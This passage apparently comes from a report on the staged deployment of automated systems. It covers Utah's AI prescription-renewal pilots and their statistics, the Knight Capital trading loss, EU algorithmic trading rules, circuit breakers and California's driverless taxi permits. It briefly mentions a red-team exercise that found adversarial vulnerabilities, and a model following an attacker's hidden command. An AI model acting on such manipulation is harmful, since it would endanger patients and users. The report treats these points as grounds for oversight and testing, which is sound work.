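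Legion can pass phase one with up to four disagreements in 250 cases. Four gives 98.4 percent agreement, but five gives exactly 98 percent, which is not enough. Four disagreements in 250 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 4 percent. If physicians would disagree with the agent 3 percent of the time in the long run, it would still have about a one in eight chance of passing. Legion's thresholds are much better than none, but with so few cases they cannot reliably separate an agent that meets the standard from one that falls somewhat short.

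The evidence is weaker still for any particular drug. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, the average is 1.3 patients per drug. Even if every drug were equally popular and each patient renewed one, about 52 drugs would have no reviewed cases by chance. Real demand is uneven, so the physicians would probably see many statins and perhaps no flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that was on the original list. After both phases the average would be about six or seven patients per drug, and six clean renewals of a drug rule out only error rates above 39 percent. (The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for such small numbers.) Cases can be pooled when drugs share the same risks, but a clean record on allergy tablets is weak evidence that the AI can safely renew blood thinners.

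Reviewers would gather evidence slowly in phase three. Suppose the agent makes one serious error in the 1,000 renewals it handles each month. Reviewers who check a random 5 percent would have a 5 percent chance of seeing each month's error, so they would need 20 months on average to find one. With a random 10 percent sample, they would need ten months. They could find errors sooner by sampling the riskier drugs more heavily.

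### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated 28 percent. The first physician to review a recommendation agreed in 91 percent of cases and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in 9 percent. A second physician reviewed the cases that needed more information. In 97 percent of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious.

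The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither account gives the number of cases, so outsiders cannot calculate the margin of error. Doctronic was still in phase one in August, so the May figures cover at most 250 patients unless the state had extended that phase.

If these percentages held for 250 requests, the agent would recommend 180 renewals and escalate the other 70 requests, about 22 of them unnecessarily. The first reviewer would accept about 164 of the recommended renewals and question 16. The second would clear about 11 of those 16, leaving five that neither reviewer accepted. With these counts, the 95 percent confidence interval for first-reviewer agreement would run from roughly 86 to 94 percent.

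The 97 percent agreement rate is biased in the agent's favor, because second physicians saw only cases that the first had questioned. Their votes could raise the rate but not lower it. A fairer check would also have given them some of the accepted cases, and they would presumably have questioned a few.

Doctronic's results of 91 and 97 percent would both miss the 98 percent threshold set for Legion. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for a meeting with its medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the agent about as often as they agree with each other. If two competent physicians differ on 9 percent of renewals, an agent cannot be expected to match a single physician 98 percent of the time. A threshold that high might then reward reviewers who approve without looking closely. Legion may reach it even with careful review, because its list of drugs is narrower, but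 the state should measure how often physicians agree with one another before it sets the threshold.

The Office welcomed the agent's caution and wrote that it was not rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help patients whom the agent sends to a physician unnecessarily. It would also change the agent after the physicians had reviewed it, so the May figures would no longer apply to the version in use. Lonkar's rule of testing each new version on fresh cases applies here.

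### Why agreement with physicians is not a health outcome

A physician who agrees with the agent is judging its decision, not whether the patient stayed well afterward, and the two can differ in several ways.

The physician reviewers judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease, the agent and the physician can make the same mistake. Seeing the agent's recommendation first may also influence the physician. Having physicians decide before they see it would remove that influence, but they could still be missing information.

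Easy cases also raise the agreement rate. If an "overly cautious" escalation means that physicians would have renewed the prescription, they would have renewed about 74 percent of all requests in the May figures, and a program that approved everything would have matched them that often. Doctronic's agent matched them about 85 percent of the time, counting both its recommendations and its escalations. That is clearly better, but by a much smaller margin than a reader might infer from the 91 percent figure.

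Harm from a renewal may also appear weeks later and be treated elsewhere. Suppose a woman on a blood thinner starts taking ibuprofen, renews her blood thinner through Doctronic, and goes to hospital a month later with internal bleeding. Doctronic has to report adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, but she may not think to tell the company, and her doctor may not know that an agent renewed the drug. If neither of them tells Doctronic, the trial would count her renewal as a success.

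Quick renewals could also improve patients' health by preventing gaps in treatment. The state cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. An agent that makes slightly more mistakes than a physician could therefore still leave patients healthier overall. To find out, the state would have to compare missed doses, hospital visits and measures such as blood pressure between people who use the agent and similar people who do not. In its three-month status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit and had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. The agent could therefore be allowed to act alone before anyone knows whether it improves health.

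### Attacks and ordinary patients

The same status report describes a third-party red-team exercise in which testers tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities to adversarial use. The Office concluded that the trial's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard stops prevent the agent from dispensing controlled substances.

This is a reasonable answer for honest patients who want their usual tablets, but it is less reassuring about people who lie to the agent or try to manipulate it. Excluding controlled drugs removes the most obvious reason to attack, but the list still contains sedating drugs and muscle relaxants that someone might want to misuse. The phases are unlikely to show how the agent handles attackers, since the first 250 patients may include none. The state would have to repeat the red-team exercise after each significant change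 to the agent.

The Office also reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Both are good signs, but a physician had authorised every renewal up to that point, so the lack of incidents is evidence about the agent and the physician together.

### Who should approve the trial?

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It wanted medical professionals to review all such proposals beforehand.

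The state refused the next day. The Department of Commerce replied that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, so the trial already met the standard of care. The department said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the design included many of their suggestions. It described the Board as advisory and invited members to review data and future proposals. It also objected that they should have agreed on their letter in a public meeting.

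The first argument applies only to phase one. The Board mainly objected to an agent renewing prescriptions on its own, and in phase two physicians no longer review renewals before they are issued. The state could have answered that objection by promising not to begin phase two until the Board had seen the phase one results, with a pass mark agreed in advance.

Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the program. This is consistent with the Department's account, since doctors can advise without making the decisions, but it helps explain the anger. In the same article, Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, compares the arrangement to giving a medical licence to a non-human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but wants AI systems to meet rigorous standards, as doctors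 do through years of training and tests.

Leaving the Board out was a mistake. Doctronic itself had proposed sharing benchmark results with the state medical board, and concerns that Utah's physicians and pharmacists raised in public soon led the state to change the trial. There is still a case against giving the Board a veto, because physicians have a professional interest in who may prescribe and the legislature created the Office specifically to test things that existing rules forbid.

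### What the state changed

In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed removing flecainide from the list. It also proposed new checks for several other drugs:

- For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the agent must ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and any worrying answer goes to a physician. Patients also need current laboratory results and regular physician visits.
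- The agent may not renew short courses of steroids. Patients on long-term prednisone must see a physician at day 60 and every quarter after that.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

People who knew the drugs made these proposals after reading the list. Counting agreements in phase one would probably not have led to them, because so few cases would have involved the riskier drugs.

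The memorandum also discusses whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a pharmacy filled, while a full record can also show failing kidneys, low blood pressure or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. But by one estimate 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the trial is meant to help. As a compromise, the Office requires Doctronic to recommend that patients share their records or accept a free video appointment, and to record the reason if they decline.

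The Office points out that ordinary renewals are also often based on little information. Covering doctors approve requests from a queue, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own file. The comparison is fair, although the memorandum concedes that a patient's history matters most in chronic disease. The Office also justified the compromise partly by citing physician review in phase one. That reason will no longer apply in phase two, so the Office should reconsider the compromise then.

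Liability was the other problem. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals in the trial from the cap. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI. But Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford University, told Marketplace that courts have not yet decided whether the company would bear the responsibility that normally falls on the doctor who signs the prescription.

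The state's slides list improvements to the trial, including the removal of one drug, revised terms, stronger record requirements and outside validation of the data. Fierce Healthcare counted 191 drugs in August, which is consistent with the removal of flecainide. The Office has also set up a joint working group with the Board.

### Scope creep

Mello had identified a further risk, which she calls "scope creep", in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (March 2026). Once an institution has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to significantly change it without the scrutiny that the original received. The State of Utah now lists Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

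The agreement lets the Office's director amend Doctronic's proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division, and it doesn't require the phases to restart. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, hopes to add diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, a class that includes popular weight-loss injections, once the company has shown that the system is safe. Each new drug would start with no reviewed cases of its own, even if the system had a good record on the others. For each added drug and each major change to the agent, the state could require a new period in which renewals are reviewed before they are issued.

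This flexibility is also useful, since the Office used the same power to tighten the trial in May. Tightening the trial by removing a drug or adding a check can safely happen overnight, but adding a drug requires new evidence.

### The position in late 2026

Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in phase one. The delay could mean that the state was being careful, that few people had used the service, or both. Without an extension, the agreement would have expired in late October 2026, before phase three could produce much evidence.

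Meanwhile, Utah widened the program, announcing new health pilots and outside evaluators on 5 October (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). According to *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026), the state signed contracts with companies and two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test tools and report back.

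August AI, Expect Fitness and Nolla Health joined Doctronic and Legion. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), August AI will authorise routine refills and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise and care plans for women, though neither had begun by 8 October. Nolla Health's agent, unlike Doctronic's, can issue a first prescription. It treats adults whose acne is not severe, and selects only from approved creams and other topical treatments.

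A physician approves each of Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the agent prescribes and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week. By the 3/*n* rule, a first stage with no errors would rule out error rates above 3 percent, and no errors over both stages would rule out rates above 0.5 percent. These limits are looser than Doctronic's, but an unsuitable acne cream is usually much less dangerous than the wrong heart drug. The daily review also improves on the Doctronic agreement, which sets no deadline for reviews in phase two, so a patient can take many tablets from a 90-day supply before a physician finds a mistake.

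Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device that needs review by the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the refill trial, which leaves the state's agreement as the main check for now. (European trial rules appear in "Rules for gradual deployment in the European Union, Singapore and the United States".)

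The state has also asked the Medical Licensing Board to help assess about 40 more proposals. That gives physicians a say before launch, as the Board wanted in April. But Utah may choose its next trials before it has health outcomes from the first. The outside evaluators could help by publishing case counts, having independent physicians judge renewals without seeing the agent's answer, and following patients long enough to record their health outcomes.

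## Trading algorithms: the Knight Capital loss and Europe's testing rules

A physician who finds a wrong renewal the next day can usually still tell the patient to stop taking the tablets, but trading firms have much less time to correct a mistake. A *trading algorithm* is a program that decides details of an order to buy or sell shares, such as its price, timing or size. Professional trading without one is now an exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets supervisor. Many of these programs follow fixed rules and contain no language model, but trading firms have long had to introduce software that acts before a person can check it, and regulators have written detailed rules for doing so.

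### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas, a brokerage in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012 its software traded 397 million shares, almost all by mistake. Knight settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without admitting or denying the agency's findings, which appear in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

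The fault was in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the market. SMARS took a customer's order, known as a parent order, and split it into smaller child orders for exchanges and other trading centres. Knight was updating SMARS because the New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new programme for small investors on 1 August.

The old version of SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders without end if activated. Knight meant to delete Power Peg during the 2012 update, and the new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched it on.

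From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

That server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

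Knight had some warning. Between 8:01 and when the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". A separate set of orders triggered the emails, but the same missing update caused them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No program enforced that limit, and the monitoring screen did not display it. At that morning's average rate, Knight took on $2 million of unwanted positions in less than a second, so an automatic block could have stopped the trading almost at once.

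Knight had a smaller accident ten months earlier. After a weekend disaster recovery test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to quote prices on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not look broadly at whether its other systems could send bad orders. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only an exact repeat of each problem.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty. SEC (2013) describes the case as its first enforcement of the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connections to the market. The penalty was less than 3 percent of Knight's trading loss, so the loss was probably the stronger warning to other firms.

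### How the rollout created the fault

During any staged rollout of software, including Google's canary releases, two versions run side by side for a time. This is safe only if both versions treat the same input in compatible ways. At Knight, setting the flag to "yes" ran the new programme on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

Knight's staged rollout also gave it no evidence about this danger. The exchange's programme did not open until 1 August, so presumably no order carried the flag during the rollout, and the server with the old code would have behaved like the others. Knight installed the code in stages, but all eight servers began receiving flagged orders together on launch day.

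Knight could have released the code more safely by installing it on all eight servers with the new function switched off and having a program confirm that the servers matched. It could then have sent a few flagged orders to one server, with a cap on the child orders that server could produce. A new flag would also have helped, because the old code would probably have ignored it.

While looking for the cause, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Flagged orders kept arriving, so those servers began running Power Peg too. The old code had never worked with flagged orders, so Knight needed to stop sending them or disconnect SMARS from the market before rolling back. The SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

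The staged rollout was only partly to blame for the missed server. A technician updating all eight servers in one evening could also have missed one, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the incident. But during a staged rollout, servers normally run different versions for days, so a forgotten one is easier to overlook.

Operators of AI agents face the same hazard if they update only some of the agents that pass work to one another. Suppose a hospital's new phone agent marks a refill "R" for "requested", while an older agent at the pharmacy desk treats "R" as "reviewed". Each agent could pass its own tests, but together they would send out refills nobody had approved.

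### Europe's rules, step by step

The EU's rules for trading algorithms are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which firms also call RTS 6. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. It applies to investment firms and follows an algorithm from development into daily use:

1. **Approval.** A person whom senior management has designated must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. The firm records when it made a change, what the change was, and who made and approved it.
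2. **Separate testing.** The firm tests the algorithm in an environment apart from its live systems. It has to show that the algorithm does nothing unintended, keeps working in stressed markets and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The firm also checks that the algorithm communicates properly with each exchange.
3. **Controlled deployment.** Before the algorithm starts, the firm sets limits on how many financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and how many trading venues it uses.
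4. **Live controls.** Automatic checks block orders with an abnormal price, value or size. A throttle disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee switches it back on. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.
5. **Kill function.** The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue. This requires it to know which algorithm and which trader or client produced each order.
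6. **Yearly validation.** The firm's risk managers review its algorithms, governance and continuity plans and write a report. Internal auditors audit the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. The review includes a stress test.

Of these controls, the throttle comes closest to a direct remedy for Power Peg. ESMA now also expects firms to catch loops by checking the running total of child orders against the parent order, as Knight's counter did before Knight moved it. The kill function would have helped less, because it cancels orders that have not yet traded, and Knight's losses came from orders that had. The regulation therefore also requires firms to plan how to shut an algorithm down and manage the positions it leaves behind.

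Controlled deployment amounts to a first stage, but the firm chooses its own limits and the regulation does not specify what results would justify raising them. Legion Health's pass marks in Utah are stricter in this respect, even though a trading firm can collect 250 cases in a few seconds.

Firms nevertheless seem to use this freedom cautiously. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, the British regulator, examined ten trading firms and found that they released algorithms in slow phases. Firms made small pilot trades in the live market and scrutinised the results. When they took an algorithm into a new market, many reviewed it as if it were new, even after years of use elsewhere.

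The FCA was less satisfied with testing before release. Some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or covered too few market conditions. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the vendor had developed the product. The regulator asked two firms for attestations, which are formal commitments to make improvements, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Hospitals and offices that rent an AI agent are in a similar position to the firms that relied on vendors, but they usually have fewer engineers.

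### Working out the stress load

For the yearly stress test, a firm doubles the highest number of messages it sent and received during the previous six months, and doubles its highest volume of trading over the same period. A message might place, change or cancel an order.

A firm whose busiest day had 31 million messages and 400,000 trades would have to test its systems with 62 million messages and 800,000 trades. Over a trading day of eight and a half hours, 62 million messages average about 2,000 a second. But messages arrive in bursts. If the busiest second had 20,000 messages, the doubled rate would be 40,000 a second. A system that fails at 30,000 messages a second would pass a test that spread the daily total evenly but fail one based on the busiest second. The regulation does not specify the interval over which to measure volume, so a careful firm would test at both rates.

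The six-month window creates another weakness. If that busiest day was in March and the peak in the following months was 10 million messages, a test in October would need only 20 million. The firm could pass at two-thirds of the load it had faced in March.

ESMA regards the message test as relatively straightforward. Testing trades is harder, because it involves the whole cycle from creating an order to processing the completed trade, and ESMA asks only for "a reasonable level of assurance" that systems can cope. Neither test would have found Knight's fault, which needed no unusual load at all. The eighth server failed on 212 small orders. (Bank supervisors use the term "stress test" for something broader, which "Bank supervisors and stress tests for AI" describes.)

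### The flash crash: when the firms pass and the market fails

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent. Most of the fall took only minutes, and the index soon recovered much of it. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

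On a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 stock index. The algorithm was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. That raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Other explanations of the crash give more weight to deliberate manipulation, but this feedback loop still shows the problem with testing firms separately.

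In a simplified model of the loop, other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *k* times within the minute. If *V* is one minute's volume, the algorithm sells 0.09*V* contracts the next minute, and that minute's volume is 10,000 + 0.09*kV*. With *k* = 1, volume settles at about 11,000 and the algorithm sells about 990 contracts a minute. With *k* = 5, volume settles at about 18,200 and the algorithm sells about 1,640. Once *k* exceeds about 11, volume keeps growing, and the algorithm sells faster and faster until it runs out of contracts or buyers.

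Now suppose the fund company had first tested its algorithm on a recording of an ordinary day. The recorded volume would have stayed at 10,000 however much the algorithm sold, so it would have sold a harmless 900 contracts a minute. The value of *k* depends on how other companies' programs respond, and a recording cannot respond. Europe's regulation requires each firm to test that its algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading, but a firm working alone can only guess at its competitors' algorithms. An interaction test would have to include them, or at least realistic substitutes. ("Testing how agents behave together: simulated markets, agent teams and a small shop" covers experiments of this kind with language-model agents.)

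### Pausing the whole market

Since tests cannot anticipate every interaction, exchanges also use *circuit breakers*, which pause trading after a sharp price move, whatever the cause. In 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's circuit breaker stopped trading in the falling futures for five seconds. Their price then began to recover, although some individual shares kept falling.

The US responded with trading pauses for individual shares. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that these began as a pilot in June 2010 and that the SEC approved a new version, Limit Up-Limit Down, in May 2012. The new version prevents trades when a share's price makes a large, sudden move. If the price does not return to its permitted range, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

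The SEC also revised the rules for halting the entire US stock market. An official guide for investors, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, sets out the current thresholds, which exchanges calculate each day from the previous close of the S&P 500:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 15-minute halt, if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. |
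| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, trading halted four times at the first threshold. The only earlier market-wide halt was in 1997, according to Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*. ThinkAdvisor's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* (2020) reports that after the halt on 9 March, Stacey Cunningham, then president of the New York Stock Exchange, said the pauses give investors time to understand what is happening and decide what to do. The halts did provide that time, but it is harder to judge whether they reduced losses, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them, and traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it.

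Some failures also don't trigger these pauses. A market-wide halt would not have stopped Knight, which was buying some shares and selling others and moved the index by far less than 7 percent.

Europe has no equivalent of the US market-wide halt, according to the trading firm Optiver's guide *5 things you should know about*. Its exchanges set their own pauses. In April 2025, ESMA sent the European Commission draft rules that would require every trading venue to have trading halts, price limits or a similar mechanism, as CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies* describes. Venues would calibrate these to each instrument's liquidity and volatility, according to The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025).

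A market-wide pause requires a measurement that everyone accepts and somebody with the power to stop everyone. Neither exists for AI agents that work in thousands of inboxes and offices. A payment network or a large booking site comes closest to providing both. It could, for example, slow all purchases by agents if refund requests suddenly reached five times their usual level.

### Which rules carry over to AI agents

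An order to buy shares has a few fields, such as the share, quantity and price, and a simple program can check each of them. A request to an AI agent can be almost anything, and so can the agent's response. The trading rules therefore apply best to agent actions that can also be expressed as a number.

| Trading rule | Counterpart for an AI agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on instruments, orders, positions and venues | Limits on accounts, actions per day, total spending and outside services | Choosing limits low enough to protect people and high enough to allow useful work |
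| Price checks | A block on payments far above the usual amount | A harmful email has no price to check |
| Throttle on repeated executions | A stop after a set number of similar actions | The agent may word the same request differently each time |
| Stress test at twice the peak | Twice the simultaneous tasks, plus longer tasks, failing tools and hostile text | No single number measures the load |
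| Kill function | Cancelling pending actions and revoking access | Nobody can recall an email that someone has read |

The stress test needs the most rethinking. If a hospital's phone agent has handled at most 600 calls an hour, the hospital can test it with 1,200 to see whether its servers cope. But 1,200 people confirming their birth dates may be an easier test than 300 people calling after a flood because they have lost their medicines and their pharmacy has closed. One of those 300 calls might require the agent to search several systems and recognise an emergency. The hospital would have to vary the difficulty and mix of requests as well as their number, and it would have no simple rule, such as doubling the peak volume, for deciding when it had tested enough.

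Language models also make a single test run less informative. A conventional trading algorithm should produce the same order whenever it receives the same data in the same state, but an agent may not, so its operator has to repeat each test, as Rabanser and colleagues did.

Supervisors have begun to address this for trading. ESMA reports that some firms now use generative AI and other advanced methods to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm then turns into orders, often with no human involved. It expects firms designing checks on their orders to consider the full range of signals such a system might produce. It also distinguishes soft blocks, which warn traders but let them proceed, from hard blocks, which traders cannot override themselves.

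This arrangement would suit many AI agents. A language model could propose a payment, and a conventional program could check it against fixed limits before sending it. The limits would hold even if the model misinterpreted the request or followed an attacker's hidden command, as long as the model could not change them. A payment of a normal amount could still go to the wrong person.

ESMA's advice on changes applies almost directly to AI agents. A firm must retest after any material change, which ESMA defines as one that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. The law firm Macfarlanes calls this definition broad in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. ESMA says firms should consider retesting after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component or replacing an outside provider.

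ESMA also warns that small adjustments can accumulate into a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests only when an update makes its algorithm's orders at least 2 percent larger. Twelve monthly updates of 1.5 percent each would make the orders about 20 percent larger without triggering a test. The firm should compare each version with the last fully tested one as well as with the previous month's.

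The regulation's requirement that compliance staff understand the algorithms in general terms is harder to meet. ESMA concludes from it that trading systems should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. A language model can always supply a reason for a trade, but the reason may not describe what produced the output. Compliance staff could more reliably describe what the system may do, what it did in tests and which limits apply.

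ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as non-binding, and neither the 2017 regulation nor the directive behind it specifically mentions AI. The EU's AI Act does not currently treat AI trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. The FCA's 2025 review likewise created no new requirements, and it covered trading algorithms in general, not agents built on language models. The FCA did say in the review that firms' testing must keep pace with the speed and complexity of their algorithms.

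## Driverless taxis in California: permits, a suspension and a power cut

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs the state's permission at each stage, whereas a European trading firm sets its own limits when it first deploys an algorithm. Two state regulators share the decision. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers and charge for rides. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been the largest test of this system. It provides more than half a million trips a week across the United States.

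### The ladder of permits

| Stage | What the DMV requires before the next stage | What the CPUC can allow |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 50,000 test miles | Free rides with a driver in the car |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 more test miles | Free rides without a driver |
| Deployment | – | Paid rides, after approval of a passenger safety plan |

The mileage requirements come from rules that the California DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 and summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

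The miles alone would be weak evidence. If a company's cars drive 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the 3/*n* rule from the Utah trial excludes only rates above about one crash per 17,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would have an injury crash about every 17 months. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case.

A DMV permit covers an *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions in which the company designed its cars to drive. *Track 1A Decision*, a proposed CPUC ruling (Baker, 2026), lists these conditions as the area, road types, speeds, weather and time of day. A company must apply again before it expands the area. Fleet size is not on the list, so a company can apparently put many more cars on the same streets without another approval.

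The CPUC's passenger safety plan covers matters such as how riders find the right car, reach a person for help and get out of danger. The commissioners vote on a company's first application for paid driverless rides, and staff can approve later expansions. Waymo waited eight months for its first approval, in August 2023, but only six weeks for approval in Los Angeles in 2024, according to the dates in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026).

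Few companies have advanced far through the state's permit stages. The Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 with a permit to test with a driver and six with a permit to test without one. Nuro was partway through the stages in May 2026. It could test empty cars without a driver and carry passengers with one, but it could not charge fares (Awan, 2026).

The April rules also changed what happens after a company gets its permit. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), police can now send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Companies must report when their cars get stuck, and the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, area or speed without suspending its whole permit. Two failures help explain why the state wanted these powers.

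### Cruise and the missing footage

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC approved driverless services by Waymo and by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Less than two months later in San Francisco, a car struck a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before it stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to DMV findings reported by Transport Topics. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another one, but it was dangerous with a person under the taxi.

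Cruise met California DMV officials on 3 October and showed them video of the accident. According to the DMV, the footage ended when the taxi first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October.

Later that month the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect and no end date. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* gives several grounds, including that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the DMV in effect sent it back to the first stage. Under CPUC rules, Cruise's authority to carry passengers in driverless cars lapsed automatically with the DMV permit.

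The omission mattered apart from the injury because a regulator deciding whether a car is safe depends heavily on recordings that only the company has. If officials had only had Cruise's account, they would have focused on why the taxi failed to stop sooner, when the more serious fault was what it did after stopping. The California DMV wrote in its order that the omission hindered its ability to evaluate the cars. The DMV treated misrepresentation as a ground for suspension in itself, which also gave other companies a reason to disclose bad footage, since they could lose their permits for hiding it even if they would not lose them for the accident alone.

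The case also exposed a gap in how the state restores a permit. The DMV told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement, but the CPUC's decisions conflict on whether it must reassess safety once the DMV is satisfied. Baker's proposal of September 2026 would let CPUC staff restore a company's authority after checking that it had fixed the problem. Staff would refer disputed or novel cases to the commissioners. San Francisco's transport agency didn't want staff to have this power if the company had misled the CPUC. That seems right, because staff can't easily judge from a company's documents whether it has become more honest.

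### The evening the traffic lights failed

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

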